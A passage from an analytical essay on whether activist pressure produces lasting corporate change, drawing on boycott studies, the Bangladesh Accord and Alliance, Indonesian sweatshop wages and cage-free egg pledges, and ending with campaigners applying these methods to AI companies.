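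In *Comment on "Frontiers"*, a reply in the same journal, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) add that sales rose by 9.2 percent even in heavily Democratic counties. Latino households, the brand's core customers, hardly changed their buying, though Black households appear to have boycotted it. But Bronnenberg and Dubé doubt that the study isolates the effect of the two campaigns, because other events could also have raised sales. Unanue made his remarks while announcing a large donation of food, which may have pleased some customers. Donors gave money to buy Goya products for food banks. Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with the products, which could have worked like a celebrity advertisement.

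Bronnenberg and Dubé also question whether sales are the right measure. The activists plausibly aimed to get Unanue censured or dismissed, and bad publicity mattered more for that than lost revenue. Bronnenberg and Dubé point out that Goya's board censured him less than six months later. But by then Unanue had publicly disputed the result of the 2020 presidential election, so the censure is poor evidence that the July boycott had a delayed effect.

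The Goya case is unusual because the company is family-owned, its customers lived disproportionately in Democratic areas, and its boycotters faced an organised counter-campaign. It still provides a rare measurement of how fast consumers' behaviour returns to normal, which took less than a month. The finding may extend to technology companies, since Tuchman also found that subscriber numbers at Spotify, the music-streaming service, kept growing despite a boycott.

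### Waiting and changing the subject

If customers forget this quickly, a company may not need to concede. In *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, March 2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue and that companies might do better to "wait it out". He had never seen so many boycotts announced in so short a time, and he wondered whether each new one diluted the effect of the rest. His advice is in slight tension with his finding that coverage damages companies, but the two are compatible if fewer boycotts now get the repeated coverage that causes the damage.

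A company can also respond without mentioning the dispute. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined press releases about good works, such as charity, disaster relief and environmental programmes, from 221 boycott targets. The average company issued 2.42 of these in the six months before a boycott and 3.37 in the six months after it, while its other press releases did not increase. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more coverage. Press releases cost little, and a company that responds this way makes no promise that critics could later accuse it of breaking. In his 2021 debate slides, King argued that movements' influence "too often leads to symbolic corporate gestures".

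*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) examines the conditions under which activists get more than gestures from companies. It covers campaigns that movement organisations waged against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s, and uses qualitative comparative analysis. This method records which conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome, instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition. Widespread protest helped activists when the company was highly visible, and when the protest coincided with supportive state action or heavy media scrutiny.

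This result only partly supports the institutional theory. Supportive state action is close to what the theory says movements need, but media scrutiny could take its place, and scrutiny is the one that fades. The two may be interchangeable for winning a change but differ in how well they protect it afterwards.

### Committees and reports as a defence

The main evidence that controversy can build institutions comes from *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015). The study tracked 300 companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that had appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, during that period. It found 210 boycotts in news reports, of which 22.4 percent ended in a concession.

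They also counted proposals on social issues that shareholders submitted for a vote at annual meetings. Under the rules at the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit one. The proposals were almost never binding. Of 1,181 submitted to the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, four got a majority.

Researchers expected companies under repeated attack to protect themselves with what they call social management devices. They tracked two: a board committee on social or environmental issues and an annual report on social responsibility. Nike adopted both in 2001, after years of accusations about sweatshops and protests at more than 40 universities. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that, across the sample, the share of companies with a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the share publishing a report rose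 from almost none to about 26 percent.

Companies that faced more boycotts or proposals in one year were more likely to start a report or create a committee in the next. The published estimates, converted into odds, imply that each additional boycott or proposal raised the odds of starting a report by about 16 percent and of creating a committee by about 26 percent. Those odds were low to begin with. In an average year, about 1.6 percent of the companies without a report began publishing one, and about 1.1 percent of those without a committee created one.

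The evidence is better for committees than for reports. The estimate for reports is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The odds of starting a report also rose by about 28 percent with each calendar year, whether or not anyone had attacked the company, so many companies were probably following a fashion. Committees show no such trend. When boycotts are counted separately from shareholder proposals, each additional boycott is associated with 65 percent higher odds of creating a committee.

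### Whether the committees changed anything

To find out what the devices did, McDonnell and colleagues needed a measure of how open a company was to activists. They used its responses to shareholder proposals. A company could agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholders withdrew it; let it go to a vote; or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, for permission to exclude it. Let P be the number of proposals that a company agreed to in a year, N the number it tried to exclude, and V the total. Its score is then

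(P² − PN)/V² if P is larger than N,

(PN − N²)/V² if N is larger than P,

and zero if they are equal. The score runs from −1, for a company that fights every proposal, to 1, for a company that agrees to them all. A company that received four proposals, agreed to two, put one to a vote and tried to exclude one would score (4 − 2)/16, or 0.125.

The study then paired each company that adopted a device with one that had seemed equally likely to do so that year but had not, making 121 pairs. From the year before adoption to the year after, the adopters' scores improved by 0.23 relative to the others. For companies that receive one proposal a year, this is equivalent to about one in four moving up a step, such as from allowing a vote on a proposal to agreeing to it. The gap was still 0.21 four years after adoption, and no company in the sample gave up its committee or report after adopting it.

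This is the best sign in these studies that pressure can have permanent effects. King's explanation in Kellogg Insight is that the devices change who works at the company. A report can contain 200 or 300 pages of measurements, so the company has to hire people who know the subject, often former activists. These employees and the committee's directors then have a professional interest in the cause.

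Most of the gap came from the companies without a device, whose scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' scores rose by only about 0.08. The devices seem to have done more to keep companies from becoming more hostile to activists than to make them friendlier. The pairing also does not rule out that a new chief executive, for example, both created the committee and took a softer line with shareholders.

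Agreeing to a proposal is also only another promise. The researchers leave open whether the devices produced real improvements, but they did compare companies' scores from an outside firm that rates social responsibility. They found no significant improvement among the adopters relative to the others. They ran this test to show that companies had not simply become more responsible in general, and the result supported that. But it is also what one would expect if the committees were the ceremonial structures that Meyer and Rowan described. The ratings are a rough measure, and the researchers had to estimate over a quarter of them because of missing data, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

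Public controversy, as defined here, was also only a small part of the pressure in the study. Shareholder proposals outnumbered boycotts by more than seven to one. SEC rules entitled shareholders to make them every year, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious bodies and investors, had coordinated such proposals since 1971. Much of the pressure the study measures therefore came from a standing organisation using a legal procedure to get companies to build further institutions. The link between boycotts and committees is the clearest evidence that controversy alone can get companies to build them.

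A committee of directors also does not meet the definition of an institutional mechanism merely by existing. It can find out whether the company is keeping its word, but the study does not show that these committees could penalize the company for breaking it, or that they did.

### Following promises to their deadline

None of these boycott studies tracks how long a company kept a concession. Research on corporate climate targets comes closer, because a target has a date on which anyone can check it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. About 9 percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent dropped the targets from their disclosures without reporting an outcome.

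About six in ten companies met their emissions targets, though in most cases no one could have forced them to. Some of this success was probably due to the pandemic, which cut emissions in 2020, and some companies may have chosen targets they expected to reach anyway. Many had also set their targets without facing a campaign. The researchers found that announcing a target improved a company's press coverage and environmental ratings, but missing one had no significant effect on either, or on its share price.

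## Factory safety in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh all came under attack over the disaster. One group responded by signing a contract with trade unions that an arbitrator could enforce, and the other set up its own safety programme. This is about as close as corporate campaigns have come to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of promise.

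Before the collapse, most companies relied on voluntary codes of conduct and hired auditors. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that after more than two decades of such schemes, workers at the lower end of clothing supply chains still faced poor conditions and chronic violations of their rights. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, weeks after the factory had earned a respected certificate for its working conditions.

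### Two agreements

Unions had drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh before the disaster. It needed four companies to take effect, but by the end of 2012 only two had signed, the American group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. Less than three weeks after the collapse, H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, agreed to join. The two global union federations signed on 15 May, and dozens of companies followed. Public outrage led companies to join within three weeks, after two years of negotiation had failed to bring in enough of them, although it helped that the unions had a text ready, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Because companies joined under public pressure, the case can't show that institutions work without controversy, though it can show what a contract adds after the controversy has passed.

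The agreement became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. In *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, Levine and Ambast (2020) put its membership at over 200 companies from more than 20 countries. Its engineers, paid for by the brands, inspected supplier factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards. The Accord published each inspection report with a repair plan and deadlines, so anyone could follow a factory's progress online. Factory owners paid for the repairs, but the brands had to agree to prices, loans or other terms that made the repairs affordable. If an owner refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from that factory. If a brand broke its own obligations, a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives heard the complaint, and either side could take the result to binding arbitration.

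Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, according to Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Gap, Target and Costco, together accounted for most North American clothing imports from Bangladesh.

The Alliance treated factories much as the Accord did. It audited buildings, gave each factory a repair plan, and suspended factories that made too little progress, which then lost their orders from all 29 members. International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* reported that the Alliance also launched a low-cost loan scheme, though it quoted critics who found the Alliance's account of its work short on specifics. But no union was a party to the Alliance's agreement, so none could take a member to arbitration for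 leaving a supplier unable to afford its repairs.

Both programmes could therefore detect and punish a factory's failures whether or not the public was watching. Only the Accord also let outsiders detect and punish a brand's failures. Comparing the two tests whether brands need an outside enforcer, but not whether factories do.

### The claims against two brands

The unions used that power twice, filing a claim against one brand in July 2016 and against another that October. The first case concerned whether the brand had made its suppliers finish repairs by the Accord's deadlines and had negotiated terms that let them pay for the work, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*.

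A tribunal of three arbitrators took office in February 2017. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it ruled in September that it had jurisdiction and that the unions had met the contract's conditions for bringing a claim. It scheduled a hearing for March 2018, but the first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract.

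The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that the two federations ran for supply-chain workers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand*. The repair money comes to roughly $13,000 a factory. Both brands had met their settlement terms by June 2018, about two years after the first claim.

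These cases are unusually good evidence for the institutional theory because the tribunal kept the brands' names confidential. Shoppers did not know which companies to boycott, so fear of a boycott explains little of the result. The brands settled more than four and a half years after the unions signed the contract, when most of the public had stopped paying attention.

Arbitration was expensive, however. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, the settlements would not have been possible if the law firm Covington & Burling had not represented the unions for free. The unions brought only two claims in five years, although the agreement had more than 200 signatories. This may be because the threat of arbitration made the other brands comply, or because the unions could not afford to bring more.

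### How much each programme repaired

If brands needed an outside enforcer, the Accord's factories should have become safer than the Alliance's. The published totals don't show this.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier factories | about 1,600 | 600 to 700 |
| Workers covered | 2.5 million | 1.21 million |
| Share of identified repairs completed | 89 percent, under the agreement that succeeded it in 2018 | 93 percent, at its close in December 2018 |
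| Who could bring a claim against a brand for neglecting suppliers | the unions that signed | no union or other outsider |

The Accord's repair figure comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups that had signed the Accord as a witness. The Accord had found more than 100,000 hazards, so thousands remained even with 89 percent repaired. The Alliance's figure comes from its own final report, which Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* summarised. The Alliance had completed 90 percent of the repairs most critical to saving lives, slightly less than its overall figure, and 428 factories had finished every major item in their original plans.

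Much of the Alliance's progress came late. Just over three years into the programme, its factories had completed 63 percent of repairs and about 55 percent of the high-priority ones, according to The Daily Star's *63pc repair works complete in Alliance factories*. The Alliance then told factories to finish the high-priority work by July 2018 or face suspension. The jump in completed repairs that followed suggests that a credible threat to withdraw orders can get factory owners to act even when no outsider can compel the companies making the threat.

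Both percentages probably overstate the programmes' progress. Suppose 100 factories each need ten repairs, and 80 have completed nine while the other 20 have completed four. Together they have made 800 of 1,000 repairs, or 80 percent. If the programme expels the 20 slow factories, the rest have made 720 of 800, and the reported share rises to 90 percent with no new repairs. The Alliance suspended 179 factories, a large number compared with its 600 to 700 suppliers. A suspended factory could keep producing for other buyers without fixing its hazards. The Accord also cut off factories that failed, so its figure may be inflated in the same way.

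The comparison has other weaknesses. Companies chose which agreement to join, and those most opposed to outside enforcement chose the Alliance. If the Accord's members already cared more about safety, the contract would look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the Alliance included the two largest retailers in the world, and factory owners may have feared losing their orders more than those of a smaller European chain. The Alliance's results may owe more to its members' purchasing power than to the design of the agreement.

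The programmes also affected each other. Some factories supplied members of both, so a repair that one programme demanded could count towards the other's total. The two bodies coordinated their work, and observers kept comparing them, as NYU Stern (2017) did in a joint status report. The Alliance's members knew that if their factories fell behind, the press and the unions would point to the Accord as proof that they could have done better. The Alliance might have achieved less without the Accord, in which case the similar totals understate the contract's effect.

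### After the first five years

Both agreements had fixed terms, so their lasting effect depended on what companies did when the agreements expired. The Alliance closed on 31 December 2018. It passed its confidential helpline, which covered more than 1.5 million workers, to a local organisation called Phulki, and its members said they would keep requiring the same level of safety, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Boudreau reports that 22 of the 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023. The other seven did not break the agreement by staying out, because it had expired. They may have monitored their suppliers in some other way, but they were no longer obliged to.

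The Accord's members and unions signed a second agreement, which took effect in May 2018 and kept arbitration in The Hague. They promised to hand the inspections to a national regulator once a credible one existed, but the Bangladeshi authorities did not want to wait. After a long court dispute in Bangladesh over whether the Accord could keep its office there, the Accord agreed in 2019 to transfer its work to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions share its board seats.

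The transfer showed that the contract bound the brands but gave the unions no power over the government of Bangladesh, where the inspectors worked. The transfer also gave factory owners a say in the body that inspects them. They had no such say under the first Accord, and having one increases the risk of capture.

The unions kept their power to enforce the brands' commitments by separating enforcement from inspection. Under the International Accord of 2021, the council inspects Bangladeshi factories, while the brands remain bound to the unions by a contract that an arbitrator can enforce. The parties renewed it in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more. The unions could therefore still bring a brand to arbitration in 2025 and 2026, more than a decade after the collapse. The contract's survival is stronger evidence that the brands' obligations have lasted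 than that the factories are safe, because safety depends on how strictly the council inspects.

The agreement also spread to Pakistan, where four brands did not intend to sign the renewed version in 2026. At each renewal, the unions need some other source of pressure to get companies to sign again.

### A randomised trial of enforcement

Companies chose between the Accord and the Alliance, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of differences between the companies. Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, avoided this problem for one part of the safety effort by randomly choosing which factories faced stricter enforcement.

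In July 2013 Bangladesh changed its labour law to require a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with 50 or more workers. Factory owners feared that the committees would lead to collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

The Alliance had decided to enforce the law on its own suppliers and was introducing its programme in stages, which allowed Boudreau to randomise the order. She assigned 41 factories to start at once and 43 to wait. Together they employed nearly 92,000 workers. In the first group, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days, approved a plan for the activities the law required, and monitored it closely for six months. Factories had to send evidence within days of each activity, and those that repeatedly failed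 to moved closer to suspension. Researchers visited all the factories before the programme began, about five months later, and nine or ten months after the first visit. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80.

The first visits showed that the law had achieved little on its own. All but one of the factories had a committee on paper, and the Alliance had recently checked that each was properly formed. Yet in 10 percent of factories the committee had never met, and only 15 percent of committees had ever assessed the factory's risks, which the law required every quarter. One committee consisted entirely of managers. When the researchers returned, the factory named worker members, but management had told those workers to take part. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of decoupling.

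Close monitoring made the committees more active. By the second visit, 56 percent of those in the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of those still waiting. Compliance with the law improved by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories typically differ), and an index of physical safety and awareness improved by about 0.15. Workers in the first group were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. The share of the workforce visiting the factory clinic each day was 15 to 16 percent lower, but only 62 factories had usable clinic records, and chance could explain the difference.

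Boudreau calls the safety gains small. Workers' job satisfaction fell slightly at first, especially in badly managed factories, and wages, employment and productivity showed no clear change. Almost all the improvement in compliance came from factories where managers already met regularly with workers. Compliance in those factories rose by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the rest. Punishing a factory for failing to comply apparently doesn't always make it able to comply.

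Even the records of the enforcer, the Alliance, were unreliable. In 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, the researchers found that the committee had not assessed risks, although the Alliance had recorded that it had. In a few cases managers had done the assessment without the committee, and in a couple the factory had falsified the record. Anyone relying on the Alliance's records would have overestimated compliance, which is a reason to treat the repair percentages with some caution too.

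The trial is strong evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. Both groups of factories worked under the same law, sold to the same companies and operated in the aftermath of Rana Plaza. They were also assigned at random, so public attention cannot explain the difference between them. The evidence on durability is weaker. Three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the difference in compliance was still about 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference in safety had shrunk to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the waiting factories had also improved. Ordinary Alliance monitoring continued throughout, so no factory in the trial was ever without enforcement.

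The trial also did not test the Accord's distinctive feature, because the enforcer was the Alliance, a group of brands that no union could sue. The Alliance paid for part of the research, but no funder could review or block the paper. Under the Alliance's programme, an outside body would penalise the company if its safety committee did nothing. The board committees studied by McDonnell, King and Soule were not shown to have such a body behind them.

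### Indonesian wages under campaign pressure

The best evidence that pressure can work without a contract comes from the 1990s, when activists attacked Nike and other companies over low pay at their suppliers in Indonesia. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began, both at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted sectors and regions and elsewhere. They found large real wage increases at the targeted firms. Those firms also invested less and made lower profits, and smaller plants became more likely to close.

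An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), reports that between 1990 and 1996, real wages for unskilled workers rose 10 to 20 percent more in textile, clothing and footwear plants than in other exporting or foreign-owned plants. Skilled workers, whom the campaigns were not about, got no such gain. This makes booming sales a less likely explanation, because a boom should have raised skilled wages too.

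The paper explains the effect with a model much like the one in the second section. A firm pays less than the legal minimum wage if

(1 − μ)·S > μ·F

where S is what it gains by underpaying, μ is the chance that somebody catches it, and F is the penalty. In the mid-1990s the fine was about $50. Suppose that underpaying gains a factory $10,000 and that it has an even chance of getting caught. The expected gain is $5,000 and the expected fine is $25, so the factory underpays. If exposure would also cost it $20,000 in orders from an embarrassed brand, the expected loss exceeds $10,000 and the factory pays the legal wage. Campaigners supplied a penalty that the law lacked.

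The campaigns had help from the law, though. When the United States threatened to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges over workers' rights, Indonesia responded by doubling its real minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse attribute a real wage increase of about 25 percent to that change alone. They could estimate the campaigns' additional effect because the minimum wage applied to all manufacturing, while the activists concentrated on a few industries. But the minimum wage also gave campaigners a definite standard that they could accuse a supplier of violating.

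The wage gains are better evidence that pressure works than that its effects last. The main comparison stops in 1996 because the financial crisis of 1997 disrupted wages throughout the country. Newspaper coverage of sweatshops was still growing in 1996. Harrison and Scorse therefore measured what companies did while the attention lasted, and the institutional theory is consistent with companies giving way during that time.

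Researchers also disagree about whether the gains reduced employment. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment. In *No Sweat?* (2024), Mahmood and Powell, who are sceptical of anti-sweatshop activism, cite a 2021 reanalysis by Makioka of the same Indonesian data. Using a comparison group built to match the targeted firms' earlier employment, Makioka found that their employment fell by 29.8 percent. Mahmood and Powell also cite an estimate by Grier and colleagues that the reaction to Rana Plaza reduced employment in Bangladesh's garment industry by more than 28 percent. Boudreau's finding of no job losses doesn't contradict that estimate, because all the factories in her trial already had to meet the Alliance's building standards, and the trial measured only the effect of stronger safety committees.

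## Company pledges on cage-free eggs

Animal-welfare groups have won promises from thousands of food companies, but no contract backs these promises and, in most places, no law does either. By contrast, the unions in Bangladesh could take brands to arbitration, and the campaigners in Indonesia could hold suppliers to a legal minimum wage. The animal-welfare groups rely mainly on publicity, so their record on eggs is a large test of whether a standing organisation can make concessions last.

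### How the campaigns work

Caged laying hens live in wire enclosures too small for them to spread their wings. Campaigners ask a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given year. A purchasing manager can work out what that would cost, and an outsider can tell whether the company has done it. Adding more welfare conditions would raise the cost and make the demand harder to explain, according to *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask*, an analysis written for campaigners.

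The groups usually begin with private talks. If the company refuses, they single it out from its competitors, publicise its conduct and protest until it signs a pledge. The same analysis calls this a form of extortion, because the groups threaten to harm the company's reputation or supply chain unless it complies. It argues that these campaigns can do lasting damage to a company's market value. The boycott studies found smaller losses, but a small threat can be enough when the demand costs little to meet.

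After a company signs a cage-free pledge, the campaign group notes the deadline and follows up. McCain, a Canadian frozen food maker, reported in 2025 that it had met its global cage-free target, but it extended the deadline for a Brazilian company it owns to 2030. The campaign group Sinergia Animal protested in São Paulo, then took its demands to Buenos Aires. By November 2026 it had an LED truck near McCain's headquarters in Toronto and a statement of support signed by 769 McCain employees, according to Sinergia Animal's *One Global Promise, Two Standards* (2026). Few people in Toronto were probably following the egg purchases of a Brazilian subsidiary, but the group was already monitoring them and created publicity when it needed it.

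Many of these groups belong to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition founded in 2016 by The Humane League, an American charity. By January 2026 it had 84 member organisations in 72 countries and claimed more than 3,000 corporate commitments (Open Wing Alliance, 2026).

### How many pledges companies have kept

The alliance also compiles the main count of kept pledges. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89 percent in the previous report (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, The Humane League). The count covered 1,147 companies, and the rate was 96 percent in Europe and 77 percent in North America (Ethical Marketing News, *New Report*). By comparison, about six in ten companies with climate targets ending in 2020 met them.

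The count has several weaknesses. It depends on what companies report about their own purchases, and the people who compile it also ran the campaigns. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, in which Betts announced the result, pointed out that the count also gives every company the same weight. If 90 small companies that each buy from 10,000 hens keep their pledges and ten large ones that each buy from a million do not, the fulfilment rate is 90 percent, but only about 8 percent of the hens have left their cages. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, counts as one company, and it missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

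The rise from 89 to 92 percent doesn't show that companies have become more punctual, because the later count gave them three more months after their deadlines. It ran to July 2025, while the earlier one ran to April 2024. Betts replied that a heavy workload had delayed the report and that the rate would have risen even with an April cut-off. But according to a comment under *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, the share of older pledges kept had risen from 89 to 93 percent as late companies fulfilled them. If so, a combined rate of 92 percent means that companies kept less than 92 percent of the pledges that had just fallen due.

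The most serious gap in the 92 percent figure is that it leaves out pledges due in 2025. There were more than 1,000 of these, nearly as many as in all earlier years together. The Humane League (2026) was still quoting the figure in May 2026. If companies had kept only half of the 2025 pledges, the overall rate through 2025 would be about 72 percent.

Early signs for 2025 are mixed. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's now buy only cage-free eggs, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed their deadlines and removed their policies from public view. In January the Open Wing Alliance named nine restaurant companies that had not reported meeting a 2025 deadline, including Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme.

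The record is much worse in Asia. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered them. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its commitment in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever reports that its eggs were 100 percent cage-free in Europe and North America in 2023 but only 7 percent cage-free in Asia and Oceania, and it has said it will end its global commitment. The IHG and Unilever figures come from *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a campaigners' press release that draws on the companies' own reports.

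Some companies have changed their pledges instead of openly breaking them. The caterer Sodexo has given itself until as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. Counts of pledges that have come due leave out postponed ones unless they use the original deadlines.

Companies can also meet a pledge partly by buying credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere, so their own kitchens can go on using eggs from caged hens. In February 2026, Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, reported 100 percent cage-free sourcing worldwide. In Asia, credits made up 38 percent of that sourcing, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), which celebrated the result. The hens may benefit just as much, but allowing credits is a looser standard than the original demand.

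### Pledges on meat chickens

Many of the same groups have asked companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, a 2016 set of standards for chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better living conditions, a less painful method of slaughter and slower-growing breeds, according to Faunalytics' *Major Food Companies Still Supporting Cruel Chicken Industry Practices*. Conventional birds grow so fast that many suffer organ failure or can't walk to their food. Slower-growing birds eat more before they reach the same weight, and farmers who give them more room can raise fewer per shed, so the meat costs more.

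The European deadline for the Better Chicken Commitment was 2026. Early that year, eight restaurant groups, which own 18 brands in Britain including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, withdrew from it. They cited supply problems and the environmental impact of slower-growing chickens, according to Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens*. They set up their own "Sustainable chicken forum", as Foodservice Footprint's *Chick n mix* reported. In an open letter quoted in Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies backtracking Better Chicken Commitments*, campaigners replied that the companies could have asked for more time. The companies withdrew instead, which suggests that the deadline was not their main objection.

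There is no single rate for meat chickens that is directly comparable to the 92 percent for eggs. Compassion in World Farming, which tracks the European pledges, grades companies on each requirement separately. Its latest report covers 107 companies, chosen for their influence from more than 410 signatories. Only 76 reported any progress figures, and progress on changing breeds lagged far behind the other requirements, according to Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025*.

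Comparing the requirements with one another is more useful than comparing eggs with meat, because a single company can meet some requirements and neglect others. Wicked Leeks' *The ‘Better Chicken Commitment’ lie* reports that, in an earlier edition of the tracker, all of Nando's chickens had natural light and enrichments such as perches, but none came from slower-growing breeds kept at lower densities. Poultry News reported that KFC said it would give its birds more room but keep the conventional breeds. Each company had the same campaigners and customers for every requirement, so these don't explain why it met some and not others, but cost probably does. KFC said farmers did not raise enough slower-growing birds, but farmers are unlikely to do so until large buyers commit to paying for them.

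### What state laws did

Campaigners in the United States also pursued legislation, so the effect of their pressure on companies is hard to isolate. In November 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens in the state, wherever the farm is. The rule took effect in January 2022, and breaking it is a crime. In 2023 the United States Supreme Court rejected a challenge by pork producers, whom the measure also covers. Poultry Times (2026) lists ten states with cage-free laws.

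About 5 percent of the American flock was cage-free in 2015, according to a comment under *Cage free in the US*. The share was 12.9 percent in 2017 and 24 percent at the end of 2021, according to a government study summarised in Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. On 1 July 2026 the country had about 149 million cage-free hens, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the whole table-egg flock at 312 million on the same date, so about 48 percent of it was cage-free.

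By a rough calculation, the laws can directly explain only part of this. The government study projected that state sales bans would cover nearly 25 percent of the population by 2026. If people in those states eat as many eggs as other Americans, the bans require about 25 percent of the flock to be cage-free. Another 5 percent was already cage-free in 2015. Company pledges are the obvious candidate to explain the remaining 18 or so of the 48 percentage points.

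The 25 points include some of the campaigns' effect, however, because some companies in California had promised to buy cage-free eggs and would have done so without Proposition 12. But the laws may also have increased the share elsewhere, since a producer that has rebuilt its barns for California can offer the same eggs in Texas, and a chain may prefer one supplier for the whole country. The timing helps a little in separating the two effects. The share more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, before Proposition 12 passed, and doubled again after 2021, when the sales bans were coming into force. The government study credits both state and company policies.

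The same problem arises in the European Union, which has banned the smallest cages since 2012 but still allows larger "enriched" ones. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that legislation could explain rises in corporate pledges that campaigners credit to their outreach.

Some states also relaxed their laws under pressure. When eggs became expensive in early 2025, Nevada suspended its ban on eggs from caged hens for 120 days, and Arizona later delayed its own ban by seven years. The federal agriculture secretary asked Congress to override the state bans.

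### Why the cheaper promises lasted

Companies kept hundreds of pledges that no sales ban covered. The institution behind these pledges was a standing organisation, the Open Wing Alliance, rather than the state. The Alliance runs yearly checks, so it meets the first section's test for campaign groups. Its record therefore supports the institutional theory, unless only legal power counts as an institution.

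The alliance did best where keeping the promise cost little. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that a leaked draft of a European Commission proposal to end cages puts the extra production cost at about 0.3 euro cents an egg, a third of it for ending the killing of male chicks. The estimate is provisional and assumes a long transition, but it shows why the threat of bad publicity could outweigh the saving from breaking an egg pledge, as the earlier model of cost and detection would predict. It also shows why the same threat failed to get restaurants to change their chicken breeds.

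Farmers' investment in cage-free housing also helps companies keep these pledges. A farmer who has removed the cages would have to pay to put them back, so supply does not quickly return to the old system when campaign pressure eases. American producers stopped reporting plans for new caged farms in 2021, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026). But about half the American flock still lives in cages, so a food company that abandons its pledge can still buy eggs from caged hens.

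### Copying the method for AI

Some AI safety advocates want to use the same method on AI companies. Tyler Johnston, a former animal campaigner, runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses the least careful AI companies to catch up with the rest of the industry. He compares this to how animal groups started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. The Midas Project chose Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, as an early target because the group thought Cognition was building risky systems, was well behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. According to a podcast summary by the Future of Life Institute, Johnston also argues for transparency as a first demand, since outsiders can ask for it before anybody has solved the technical problems. Holden Karnofsky also discussed the cage-free campaigns' lessons for AI in 80,000 Hours' *Holden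 Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He works at the AI developer Anthropic, and his former employer, Open Philanthropy, helped fund the campaigns.

The argument is strongest for demands that resemble the demand for cage-free eggs. Anyone can see whether an AI company has published its safety tests by a given date, and publishing them is fairly cheap. Delaying a profitable model is more like changing the breed of chicken. The company could lose its place in the market, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay had been long enough.

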